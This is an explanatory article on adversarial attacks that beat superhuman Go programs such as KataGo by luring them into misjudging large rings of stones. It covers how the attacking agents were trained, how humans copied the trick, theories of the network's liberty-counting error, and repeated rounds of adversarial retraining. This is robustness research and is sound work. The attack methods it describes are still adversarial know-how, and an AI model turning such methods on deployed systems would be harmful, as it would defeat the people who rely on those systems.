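The search formula explains why. Suppose that in the diagram above, KataGo is evaluating a move elsewhere on the board. To find that this move loses, the search has to follow White's moves at a, b and c, with KataGo's replies in between. At White's turns, it should follow the move that is worst for KataGo. But if the value head rates almost every position in this branch at 0.99, its ratings don't distinguish White's three killing moves from the rest. When the values are equal, the formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities.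 If the policy head gives each killing move 5 percent, only about one visit in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) reaches the capture.

That one visit returns a value close to 0, which hardly affects an average over thousands of values close to 0.99. The search will now return to the capture more often, but it will also try other replies for KataGo that are still valued at 0.99. It has to refute these replies one by one before the move elsewhere looks worse than the move at a. If the trap needs a fourth White move, the search needs about 20 times as many visits to reach the capture for the first time.

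The policy head also contributes to the problem, since KataGo lost every game in which it chose moves using only the policy head.

During training, the adversary gradually learned to set up captures that KataGo's search did not detect in time. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. It surrounded them with kos and with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often doomed its own stones by filling one of their last two liberties to connect two groups. This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because it could usually still save the group right up to the capture. By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly attacking rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began regularly setting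 traps in which the ring was already lost several moves before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured this delay in 25 wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves after at ten million. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Every trap that worked at ten million visits took at least five moves.

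For a more extreme test, they took five random games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. They returned to the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won and gave it one billion visits, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are probably harder than the first ten, since a trap has to be well hidden to work against a million visits.

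The samples are small because an expert had to analyse every position by hand. But the results consistently show that more search helps, and that the program needs far more of it than the positions' difficulty for a human would suggest. Unlimited search would eventually find the right move in any position, but a program with an accurate value function would not need it here.

### Human players

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer assistance. His results are on the *Human games* page of FAR AI, the research organisation to which several of the researchers belong. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

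Pelrine then gave the same bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. A nine-stone head start would normally make a top human practically certain to beat any opponent.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each had 100,000 visits per move. In this match KataGo used a newer network that was probably at least as strong as the 2022 one. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

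His game against KataGo follows the same pattern as the adversary's. By move 36 he had a small group in the upper right for KataGo to surround. At move 95 he created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, so completing it was not a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in the upper right could no longer escape.

In the nine-stone game, the small inner group was harder to set up because the bot's extra stones surrounded it from the start. Pelrine's encirclement was complete by move 141 but full of gaps. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones in it, but did neither. Pelrine captured the bot's ring, and the bot resigned at move 227.

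*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer about the attack, describes how strong amateurs can carry it out. The player first makes a small group in the program's territory with barely enough space to live. While the program surrounds it, the player loosely surrounds the program's stones and then starts to fill their liberties. The player should do this even if a count suggests the program will win the race to capture, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of fighting for its group.

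An algorithm found the strategy using a great deal of computation, and one reader of the explainer objected that humans were only carrying it out. That is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but Pelrine must have extracted a general idea from the games, because the adversary never explained anything to him and he could not have memorised replies to everything KataGo might do. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the adversary had found a strategy that people can learn, rather than one special sequence of moves. A person can describe this weakness in terms of groups, liberties and encirclement well enough to win games, which sets it apart from weaknesses that depend on a precise arrangement of meaningless stones.

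### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

The adversary also played two programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 games (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both programs won most of their games against KataGo's 2022 network when KataGo used 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman at these settings.

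Two of the wins against Leela Zero shown in *Adversarial policies in Go* were by 354.5 and 367.5 points. Komi was 6.5, so the adversary owned all 361 points of the board at the end of both games. The researchers had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero had to keep playing to the end.

The adversary's 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo is high for a player of its general strength, which should practically never beat a program that beats professionals. The adversary ranked as a novice on KGS. In the comments on the explainer, one of the researchers calculated that a human who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3245, good enough for the top 250. Because the adversary played only 142 games against ELF OpenGo, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent, but even 1 percent would be far more than general skill can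 explain.

The low figures don't show that the other programs judge rings much better than KataGo does. During these games the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it constantly mispredicted their moves. In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player who had watched many of the games adds that the adversary relies on memorised habits of KataGo while it sets the trap. Another program may be just as unaware of the danger but happen to ruin the plan by choosing a different move from several that look equally good.

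The same player noticed that the adversary often blunders even in winning positions. KataGo seldom punishes these mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Human attackers are usually worse at setting up the ring, but once they are winning, they tend to close off every escape. This would explain why Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero while the adversary won one in sixteen, although Leela Zero had about ten times as many visits in the adversary's games.

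Programs can also be tested on individual positions, which avoids the difficulty of setting the trap. David Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (an independent reimplementation of AlphaZero) on selected positions with rings. He reports in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili appeared to show the same misjudgements in FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs, but the researchers had not confirmed this when they cited the video. Misjudging a test position doesn't prove that an opponent could create that position in a game. However, Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack successfully against FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai.

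### How well novices handle these positions

Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. His wins over the passing adversary were by more than 250 points, so the cyclic adversary seems to have learned more ordinary Go.

These games are limited evidence about novices, because the adversary had never trained against a human. An adversary trained against Wang for a million games might have found a mistake he makes consistently. The researchers doubted that a better model of the human opponent would have helped much, but their doubt applies only to an adversary that has specialised in KataGo.

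A player can also beat the adversary without judging a ring correctly, because it can escape the trap by accident, as one of KataGo's early networks did. Wang and colleagues noticed that this much weaker network became harder to beat when the adversary switched to attacking large groups with few liberties. They suspect that the network did not see the threat but played many defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group. Human beginners often do the same because they can't tell whether a defence is necessary.

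A better test would show novices the deciding positions and ask them for a move, but Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. The claim that novices can handle these positions rests on Pelrine's assessment of the moves KataGo missed and on how little knowledge some of them require. In the diagram, a player only has to count three empty points and notice that one of them leads out.

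## Counting liberties as a set or as a running sum: the leading explanation

To judge whether a ring is safe, a player counts each empty point next to it once. David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the network instead adds up liberties stone by stone, and that on a ring it counts the same ones repeatedly. Wu explained the idea in comments on the online explainer about the attack. He had sketched it earlier, under the name lightvector, in the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*.

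### Two ways to count

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Information about a liberty ten stones away takes about ten layers to arrive. Training adjusts each layer separately, so the network has to learn the same rule again in every layer.

A simple way to count liberties under these conditions is to pass partial totals along the chain. In Wu's example, a stone in a row has one liberty of its own and receives totals of 3 from the east and 1 from the west. The network passes 4 west and 2 east, and the stone's complete total is 5. The network never sends a total back the way it came, so the stones to the east don't count their own three liberties twice.

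To compare this with the correct count, let $C$ be a chain and $E(s)$ the set of empty points next to a stone $s$. The number of liberties is the size of the combined set:

$$L(C) = \Big|\bigcup_{s\in C} E(s)\Big|.$$

A point that touches two stones belongs to both of their sets, but the combined set contains it only once.

For the running sum, let $\ell(s)$ be the number of liberties that the stone $s$ contributes, and let $N(s)$ be the neighbouring stones of the same chain. All messages start at zero. At each step, the message from $s$ to its neighbour $t$ becomes

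$$m_{k+1}(s\to t) = \ell(s) + \sum_{u\in N(s),\,u\neq t} m_k(u\to s),$$

and the total at $s$ after $k$ steps is

$$T_k(s) = \ell(s) + \sum_{u\in N(s)} m_k(u\to s).$$

If a chain has no loops, only one route connects any two stones, so each stone's liberties reach $s$ exactly once. The total stops growing once the messages from the farthest stones have arrived, and it then equals $L(C)$ if no liberty touches two stones. Wu's version of the sum includes a penalty for shared liberties, which a few layers could compute because the stones involved are close together.

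On a ring, a message can travel round to where it started. The count would still be right if each message were a set of points instead of a number, because adding a point to a set that already contains it changes nothing. But sets take much more memory. A yes-or-no mark for each of the board's 361 points would not fit into the 256 values that KataGo's 2022 network stores at each point in a layer, although a network could compress the information.

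Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake when their code moves through a network and doesn't record which points it has visited. Without that record, the code is shorter and works on any network shaped like a tree, but it fails when the connections form a loop.

### A ring of 16 stones

In the following invented position, Black's ring has 16 stones, which form the outline of a 5-by-5 square. The ring has four liberties, at a, b, c and d.

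```
O O O a O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
b X O . O X c
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O d O O O
```

The position is only for counting, since in a game Black could capture the eight White stones inside by playing at the dot.

The liberties nearest the ring's upper right corner stone are two stones away in each direction, at a and c, so the stone's total after two steps is 2. After six steps the total also includes b and d and is correct. But the messages keep going, and after ten steps each direction has added a liberty that the other had already counted.

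Now suppose the ring's upper left corner stone is White. Black's stones no longer form a ring, but they still have the same four liberties and enclose the White stones in the middle, because stones don't connect diagonally.

| Steps | Total on the ring | Total with the corner cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 (one circuit) | 8 | 4 |
| 32 (two circuits) | 16 | 4 |

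Stopping after six steps wouldn't solve the problem, because the network would then undercount the liberties of long chains, which are far more common than rings. In a straight line of 16 stones, information about a liberty at one end needs 15 steps to reach the other end.

An inflated total matters because players compare liberties to decide who will win a race to capture. If White's surrounding stones had seven liberties, a player who counted four for Black's ring would know it was in trouble, but a count of 16 would suggest that Black could safely play elsewhere. Eyes could be miscounted in the same way. Wu, writing as lightvector, describes an algorithm that walks along the group in every direction and adds up eyes as well as liberties, so a ring with one eye could seem to have two and therefore to be alive.

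This calculation is an idealisation, and nobody has measured such totals inside KataGo. KataGo's network has a fixed number of layers with different weights, and it need not add whole numbers. The formula also overcounts on any small loop, even a solid 2-by-2 block of stones, but KataGo clearly handles small loops. If the network does use a running sum, it must have learned to correct for them.

### Why training left the error in place

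Wu considers small loops easy to learn. A few layers are enough to recognise the ring of stones around a one-point eye, such shapes appear constantly, and the network needs to recognise them anyway to find eyes.

Wu guesses that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. He bases this partly on professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually attracts attention in Go commentary. He also points to KataGo's training run. After it began starting a few tenths of a percent of its games from positions with rings, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that such positions had been much rarer before.

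Even if only 0.1% of KataGo's 56.6 million training games had one, that would be more than 50,000 games, so the training data may well have contained thousands of weak rings. But a correct counting method would use more of the network's capacity and improve its forecasts in very few games. Because training favours whatever reduces the average error most, the network nearly always had something more useful to learn.

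The wrong method also often gives the right answer on large rings. The best-known example is the two-headed dragon, a group whose two eyes both look false but keep it alive. In this invented position, White also occupies every point just outside the diagram.

```
O O O O O O X X O
O X X X X X X p X
O X O O O O O X X
O X O . O . O X O
X X O O O O O X O
X q X X X X X X O
O X X O O O O O O
```

Black has two chains, one along the top and left and the other along the right and bottom. Their only liberties are p and q. At each of these points the two chains meet without being connected, and White has stones on two opposite diagonals. Black is alive because both chains touch both eyes. If White plays at p, the new stone has no liberties and captures nothing, since each chain still has q, so the move is illegal. A White move at q is illegal for the same reason. Judged locally, however, both eyes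 are false, because White could normally capture one of the chains by playing there.

But if the Black stone in the fourth row on the left were White, the ring would be broken. The chain along the top would then have p as its only liberty, and White could capture it by playing there. So whether the eye at p is real depends on stones at the far side of the ring.

A network that overestimates the liberties or eyes of such a ring would still be right to call it alive. According to lightvector, large rings in natural games are often alive for similar reasons, so even the rare games that contain one don't always expose the error. He adds that AlphaZero-style programs were already known to misjudge two-headed dragons. The attack was new because it automated the search for such positions.

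### Cutting the ring

The best evidence that rings are the problem comes from small edits to positions that KataGo misjudges. Wu reports that in many of these positions, the misjudgement goes away when he breaks the ring, even if he keeps the other tactically important features. For example, KataGo judges the position correctly when he cuts the ring without letting the enemy group inside escape, as with the white corner stone. This holds whether most of the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group.

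One participant in the discussion doubted that miscounting around a ring fully explains the failure, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which some liberties are inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because if KataGo can handle inside liberties without a large ring but fails when there is one, the ring must cause the failure.

Wang and colleagues made similar but more tightly controlled comparisons, looking for pairs of positions that differed as little as possible, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. In a position they built by hand, they swapped the colours of the stones at the break, which left the score, the best moves and every group's liberties and status unchanged. In a position from a game between KataGo and one of the researchers, they changed the colour of a single stone, which altered the score by at most one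 point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently, even though the ring's owner was doomed in all four.

These edits rule out several simpler explanations, because large groups, surrounded enemy stones and a shortage of liberties all remain after the cut. But the edits don't show that KataGo counts the same liberties twice. It might have learned a rule of thumb that closed rings are safe, perhaps because most of the rings in its training games were. Breaking the ring would remove the error in that case too.

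Varying the length of the ring could help separate the two possibilities. In 32 steps, the running sum goes around a 16-stone ring twice and reaches 16, but it goes around a 32-stone ring with four liberties only once and reaches 8. If KataGo uses something like the running sum, it should therefore overrate the longer ring less. A rule that closed rings are safe predicts no such difference. Wu describes his tests only informally, with an illustration of three cases, and neither he nor Wang and colleagues report varying length and liberties systematically.

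KataGo also misjudges some rings that aren't quite closed, such as one with a single stone missing in the game that Pelrine analysed move by move. A strict sum along touching stones would stop at the gap and give the right answer. The hypothesis still fits if the network passes totals across gaps that the owner can close at any time. A strong player has to treat such stones as connected, since most groups in Go consist of several chains linked this way.

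Double counting is also unlikely to explain all of KataGo's trouble with liberties. Early in its training, the adversary captured groups in a variety of ways to beat an old version of KataGo that played without search, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the early versions had significant trouble judging liberties in general. The later attacks on large groups surrounded by kos mostly didn't involve rings either. KataGo's judgement of liberties seems approximate in several respects, but only the error on rings persisted with large amounts of search.

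### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on their matched positions. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel contains one number for every point on the board. Completing or breaking the ring made little difference in most channels, but at layer 26 two or three channels changed across the entire board.

The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the position fixed and compared the 2022 network with a later version that had trained on rings. This suggests that the extra training affected those channels in much the same way as removing the ring. In a pair of positions where the ring was alive whether or not it was closed, the channels still differed, but less. As a control, the researchers moved an unrelated stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and the difference disappeared.

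These results show that some of KataGo's activity depends on whether a ring is closed, but not that these channels store a liberty count. A total passed along the ring should mainly change the values at the ring's own stones, but these channels changed everywhere. Their sign also depended on whose turn it was. That would fit a general assessment of who is ahead, which changes when KataGo's evaluation of a huge group changes. The fainter difference for the living ring also fits, since closing that ring doesn't affect the game's result.

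Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. The 2022 network and the retrained version differed little up to about layer 11, began to diverge clearly around layer 16, and split more sharply at layers 21 and 22, so the mistake probably arises before layer 26. An error that builds up as totals pass from layer to layer would appear late, but so would almost any mistake about a complex property of the board. The researchers suggest that intervening on the channels at layer 26 might make KataGo more robust. Changing the activity in those channels and checking whether the misjudgement goes away would also test their role more directly than comparing the two networks.

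KataGo is also less local than Wu's comparison with a game of telephone implies, because its global pooling layers can carry information across the board in one step. The summary figures these layers compute could easily produce the board-wide changes at layer 26. But they don't record which stones belong together, so they can't by themselves provide the number of liberties of a particular chain. Pooling probably doesn't cause the misjudgment of rings either, since KataGo introduced it as an improvement on earlier designs, and earlier programs also misjudge rings.

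Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that his broad explanation, a convolutional network combined with a shortage of examples, was right, even if some details were wrong. He said he had no explicit confirmation of the claim about the running sum.

Nobody appears to have confirmed this explanation since. Haoxing Du wrote in a comment that one group in an interpretability programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked into a related problem about counting liberties but didn't get very far. She had studied Leela Zero's policy network, though not this attack, and thought a rough explanation of why the attack works would probably not be hard to find.

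### A transformer in place of the convolutions

If convolutions are responsible, a network without them should evaluate rings better. When one of the attack's researchers raised this, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network originally developed for images. It divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points, and in every layer each patch can draw information directly from any other, so information doesn't have to travel along the stones one point at a time. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, but trained the transformer only on games that transformers had played against themselves, so it could not have copied the error from KataGo's games.

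The final network had 16 layers, and training it and its smaller predecessors took 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was 3974, about 100 points above the human record. It reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it beat Yilun Yang (7-dan) by 12 points and then split two games with Ryan Li (4-dan).

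The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against this network at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary plays like a novice, and the published wins were by 86.5 points or more. Tseng and colleagues then adapted the adversary to the transformer with another 409 GPU-days of training. The adapted version won 78 percent of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, although the transformer had used at most 2,048 visits during the adversary's training.

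The adapted adversary tends to build small inner groups on a crowded board. In one game on the project's page, the transformer closed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside at move 255. The adversary then played inside the ring again and built a new inner group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine himself also beat the transformer when it used 65,536 visits. He made sure the stones surrounding the ring had plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have had to detect the danger early.

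As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in much the same way. It was about as strong as an earlier, 8-layer version of the transformer. The adversary they had adapted to the transformer also beat the convolutional network easily, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary only at a somewhat higher playing strength than the convolutional network, which may mean it is slightly more robust. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away as the networks became stronger.

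A 16-layer transformer might still be too shallow to follow a large ring. This should matter less on smaller boards, where rings are shorter. But the adapted adversary also won on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a slightly deeper transformer would probably not help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper one would.

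The experiment refutes the idea that only convolutional networks have this problem, but it doesn't refute the running-sum explanation. A transformer can attend directly to distant points, but its input doesn't list the stones in each chain. It still has to compute over several layers which stones are connected, and it could learn to add up partial totals as it does. Or it might have learned a different shortcut that fails on the same positions. Wu allowed for this when he wrote that AlphaZero-style networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another". The other half of his explanation, the shortage of examples, applies to the transformer as much as to KataGo.

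### Self-play's narrow experience

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation now that convolutions have been ruled out as the common cause. In self-play, a program's only opponent has the same strength and chooses moves in the same way, which may make the program less likely to explore unusual positions. Neither side is trying to set a trap with a ring, so weak rings remain rare however long the training continues.

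When a weak ring does appear, self-play may also reinforce the error. If both copies of KataGo evaluate the ring as safe, neither attacks or defends it, so it survives and the final score matches their mistaken evaluation. The value head's 99 percent estimate might even accurately predict how KataGo's games against itself would end from such a position.

A deeper search could break this circle by finding the capture, but KataGo's training searches were probably too small to do so reliably. They used at most 1,500 visits in the later part of the run. Even with 5,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in only two of the sixteen test positions from games it had lost. The traps in those games may have been harder to see than a weak ring that arises by accident, so KataGo may have corrected itself somewhat more often in training.

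The transformer's games against Ryan Li give some independent support to the idea that experience matters. It lost the first game after falling behind in the Flying Dagger opening. Tseng and colleagues didn't have the special starting positions that KataGo's training uses for this opening, so the transformer trained without them. A known weakness of earlier programs then reappeared in the new architecture. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the transformer won by 4 points. However, people also find the Flying Dagger hard, whereas the right move in a ring position is often obvious to them.

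Limited experience alone doesn't explain why cutting the ring makes a difference. The edited positions, with a surrounded group and a cut at the corner, are hardly more typical of normal games than the originals, yet KataGo judges them correctly. Something about how the network generalises must therefore make it misjudge closed rings. The running sum would explain this error, and self-play would explain why training didn't correct it.

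*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) provides some evidence that the architecture still plays a part. It uses positions from the cyclic adversary's games to test a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary, this network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. It learned from games played by people and convolutional programs, with no self-play of its own. Its vulnerability therefore weakens the case that self-play specifically causes the error, although some of the games came from programs that probably shared it. A cleaner test would train the same architecture once through self-play and once against varied opponents, and compare how the two versions evaluate rings.

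The two causes could also reinforce each other. Another commenter in the thread where Wu gave his explanation imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. If an adversary kept building rings in the upper left corner, the network could learn to be careful there. The adversary would then win in another corner until the network adapted again, perhaps forgetting what it had learned about the first. In that case, more varied opponents would change where the network fails without teaching it to recognise rings in general.

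## Has retraining given KataGo the concept?

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by adding positions with rings to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. KataGo may have learned to count each liberty once, which would let it judge a ring of any size, anywhere on the board. Or it may only have seen enough examples to judge those rings and others that look much like them.

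Both players would survive the original attack, so a useful test has to change it. If KataGo has the concept, it should also withstand new variants that humans find no harder than the original. The comparison with humans matters because some fights over rings are difficult for everyone, and a program that understood rings could still lose them.

A win with many visits is weaker evidence that KataGo has the concept than a win with few, because search can save a ring of stones that the value head misevaluates.

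### The human standard

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard, human robustness, that makes the comparison with humans more precise. The human in this standard has "ordinary skill", a phrase from patent law for normal knowledge of a field, without genius. An all-knowing observer picks the moment when the human takes over, because a human who had to pick it would need to foresee the program's mistakes or play better than the program throughout. A human with hindsight would know more about avoiding the mistake than an ordinary player does.

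A defence must be deliberate to count, which excludes accidental ones such as a beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already dead. Beginners lose this protection when they learn the capture is unnecessary.

None of the programs in the study meets even the weakest version of this standard. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually 100 percent of the time. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. That group has few liberties and cannot be defended.

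The researchers also use a measure called training-compute robustness, which is the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a given rate. An actual attack gives only an upper limit, since another may need less computing. The researchers usually express the amount as a share of the computing used to train the program. For a win rate of 50 percent, that share can't exceed 100 percent, because a second copy of the program would win half the games.

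A third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. By that standard, none of their retrained programs gained much from extra search against the strongest adversaries.

### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08 percent of its self-play training games to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still plays both sides in these games, but the ring is already on the board at the start. If the capture is only a few moves away, the search is more likely to find it, and the result then corrects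 the value head.

Retraining worked well on familiar cases. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. The interview is undated, but the interviewer mentions that the attack came out "a year or two ago", so it probably dates from 2024 or 2025.

Retraining worked less well when researchers adapted the adversary. Wang and colleagues trained their original adversary further against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against later networks.

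| KataGo network | Time since ring training began | KataGo's visits | Adapted adversary's wins | Adversary's computing as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares in the last column include all of an adversary's training from its random start. Adapting an existing adversary took much less computing. The one that beat the May 2024 network took about 290 GPU-days more than the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, or 0.7 percent of the computing used to train KataGo by then.

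The adversaries' rising win rates give no sign that another year of training on ring positions was closing the gap, though they don't prove that KataGo got worse, because each network faced a different adversary. In February 2024 the developers even added positions from the adversary that beat the December 2023 network, and the May 2024 network trained on them.

The new attacks differ from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. In sample games on the *Positional adversarial training* page of the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network gives the group inside the ring a distinctive shape with two cuts. The one that beat the May 2024 network produces a larger, oblong ring. In one of its games, KataGo, searching with 65,536 visits, made a losing mistake by closing the ring at move 198, and the adversary captured the ring at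 move 233.

Retraining made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72 percent of its games against the 2022 network at ten million visits. None of the adapted adversaries won as often against a retrained network, even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

Kellin Pelrine played against the December 2023 network himself. He first copied the attack with the two cuts, at 512 visits, and needed more than 20 attempts to win once. In several failures he had the whole trap in place, but KataGo detected the danger in time. He eventually succeeded by disguising his last threat against the ring as a threat to cut off its tail, a valuable capture in itself. The move also filled one of the ring's liberties, and saving the tail would have cost KataGo the entire ring. KataGo apparently detected this, played elsewhere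 and gave up the tail. It was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but on its next move it played elsewhere again.

Pelrine then tried the larger ring and won on his third attempt, although KataGo now had 4,096 visits. At move 142, KataGo made an eye for its ring while there were still points to gain elsewhere, which suggests that it detected some danger. It then let him wall the ring in, and at move 232 it missed its last chance to save it. Practice must explain some of the difference, since he had already spent more than 20 games on the earlier attack. Still, the researchers consider the larger ring much easier for a human attacker to learn. If KataGo had learned to judge rings in general, a larger ring should not have made it so much easier to beat.

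### Nine rounds of attack and defence

After a single round of retraining, the attacker can always adapt to the new network. Tseng and colleagues therefore repeated the process to see whether it would eventually eliminate KataGo's weaknesses. They started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, the researchers first trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a fixed copy of that adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved network until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its computing limit. This method needs more games than starting from selected positions, but it doesn't require knowing which positions to select.

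The large share of unusual games made the final network weaker. When both networks used 4,096 visits, it lost 66 percent of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. It is still far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

Within each round, the retrained networks quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of their games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and they continued to beat the earlier ones. They avoided the cycle of learning and forgetting that a commenter had imagined for a network attacked in one corner after another. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from all the previous rounds.

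But the networks rarely won every game, even though the adversaries play terribly in most other respects. The networks also still lost often when they had hardly any search. Even against attacks it had trained on, KataGo seems to have relied partly on looking ahead.

The adversaries could usually beat the networks from earlier rounds as well. Their training data no longer contained games against those networks, so they probably weren't reusing attacks that had worked before. More likely, each new attack exploited a weakness that KataGo had had all along and that the earlier rounds had not fixed.

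Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against the adversary from the ninth round and two others that they trained separately.

| Adversary | Starting point | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of the final network's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | Eighth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | Early version of the original, before it used rings | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
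| "Stalling" adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 91.5% | 5% | – | 9% |

The ninth-round adversary tends to start with a diamond of four stones in the centre. In the first game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo, using 65,536 visits per move, had completed a ring around the diamond by move 80. The adversary finished encircling that ring at move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured it at move 231.

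The atari adversary is the better test of whether the defence carries over, because it didn't learn from any of the intermediate networks. It began as a version of the original adversary that mostly didn't attack rings, but it learned to attack them when trained against the final network. Rings were therefore still a worthwhile target after nine rounds of practice with them.

Its name comes from the Go term for a chain with one liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones with only one. It also gets KataGo to connect its ring with bamboo joints, where two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can connect on the other, so the joint is a strong connection in normal play. But each time KataGo connects, it uses up a liberty. In a published game, the adversary threatened to split the joints from move 217 on. KataGo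 connected at moves 218 and 220, made the fatal mistake at move 222 and lost everything on the next move. A human would only have needed to leave the last liberty open, for example by taking some of the stones the adversary had left open to capture.

At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60 percent of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unprotected KataGo. But when it stopped improving, it was still winning only 4 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the 2022 network almost every time. The final network is the same at 512 and 4,096 visits, so its evaluation must still be wrong in many of the positions that lead to these losses. But its evaluation probably registers the danger early enough for a moderate search to find it, which the 2022 network's did not.

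The stalling adversary passes for the first few moves. In one game it placed its first stone at move 9. When KataGo is White, it could answer the first pass with a pass and win by komi, but one of its default settings prevents this. The researchers say that changing the setting defeats the adversary, though they expect they would then have found another. The trap is fairly conventional, and the group inside the ring resembles those of the original adversary. KataGo had trained against that adversary in the first round, but it still lost more than 90% of its games against the stalling adversary at 512 visits.

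In the alternating rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The shares in the table can make attacking seem to take less computing than defending because they compare each adversary with everything that went into the final network, including KataGo's original training and the eight earlier rounds of attack. Teaching KataGo to beat an adversary that no longer changes takes little computing. Finding enough different attacks for it to learn from takes far more, and KataGo needs them because learning to stop one attack gives it little protection against the next.

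### One missing concept or many separate flaws

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Retraining gave KataGo many examples in which cyclic shapes decided the game, but it still didn't learn to use this feature reliably.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because Wang and colleagues had already found channels in the 2022 network whose activity depends on whether a ring is closed. A more plausible claim is that KataGo doesn't use this information to judge in general whether a ring will live or die.

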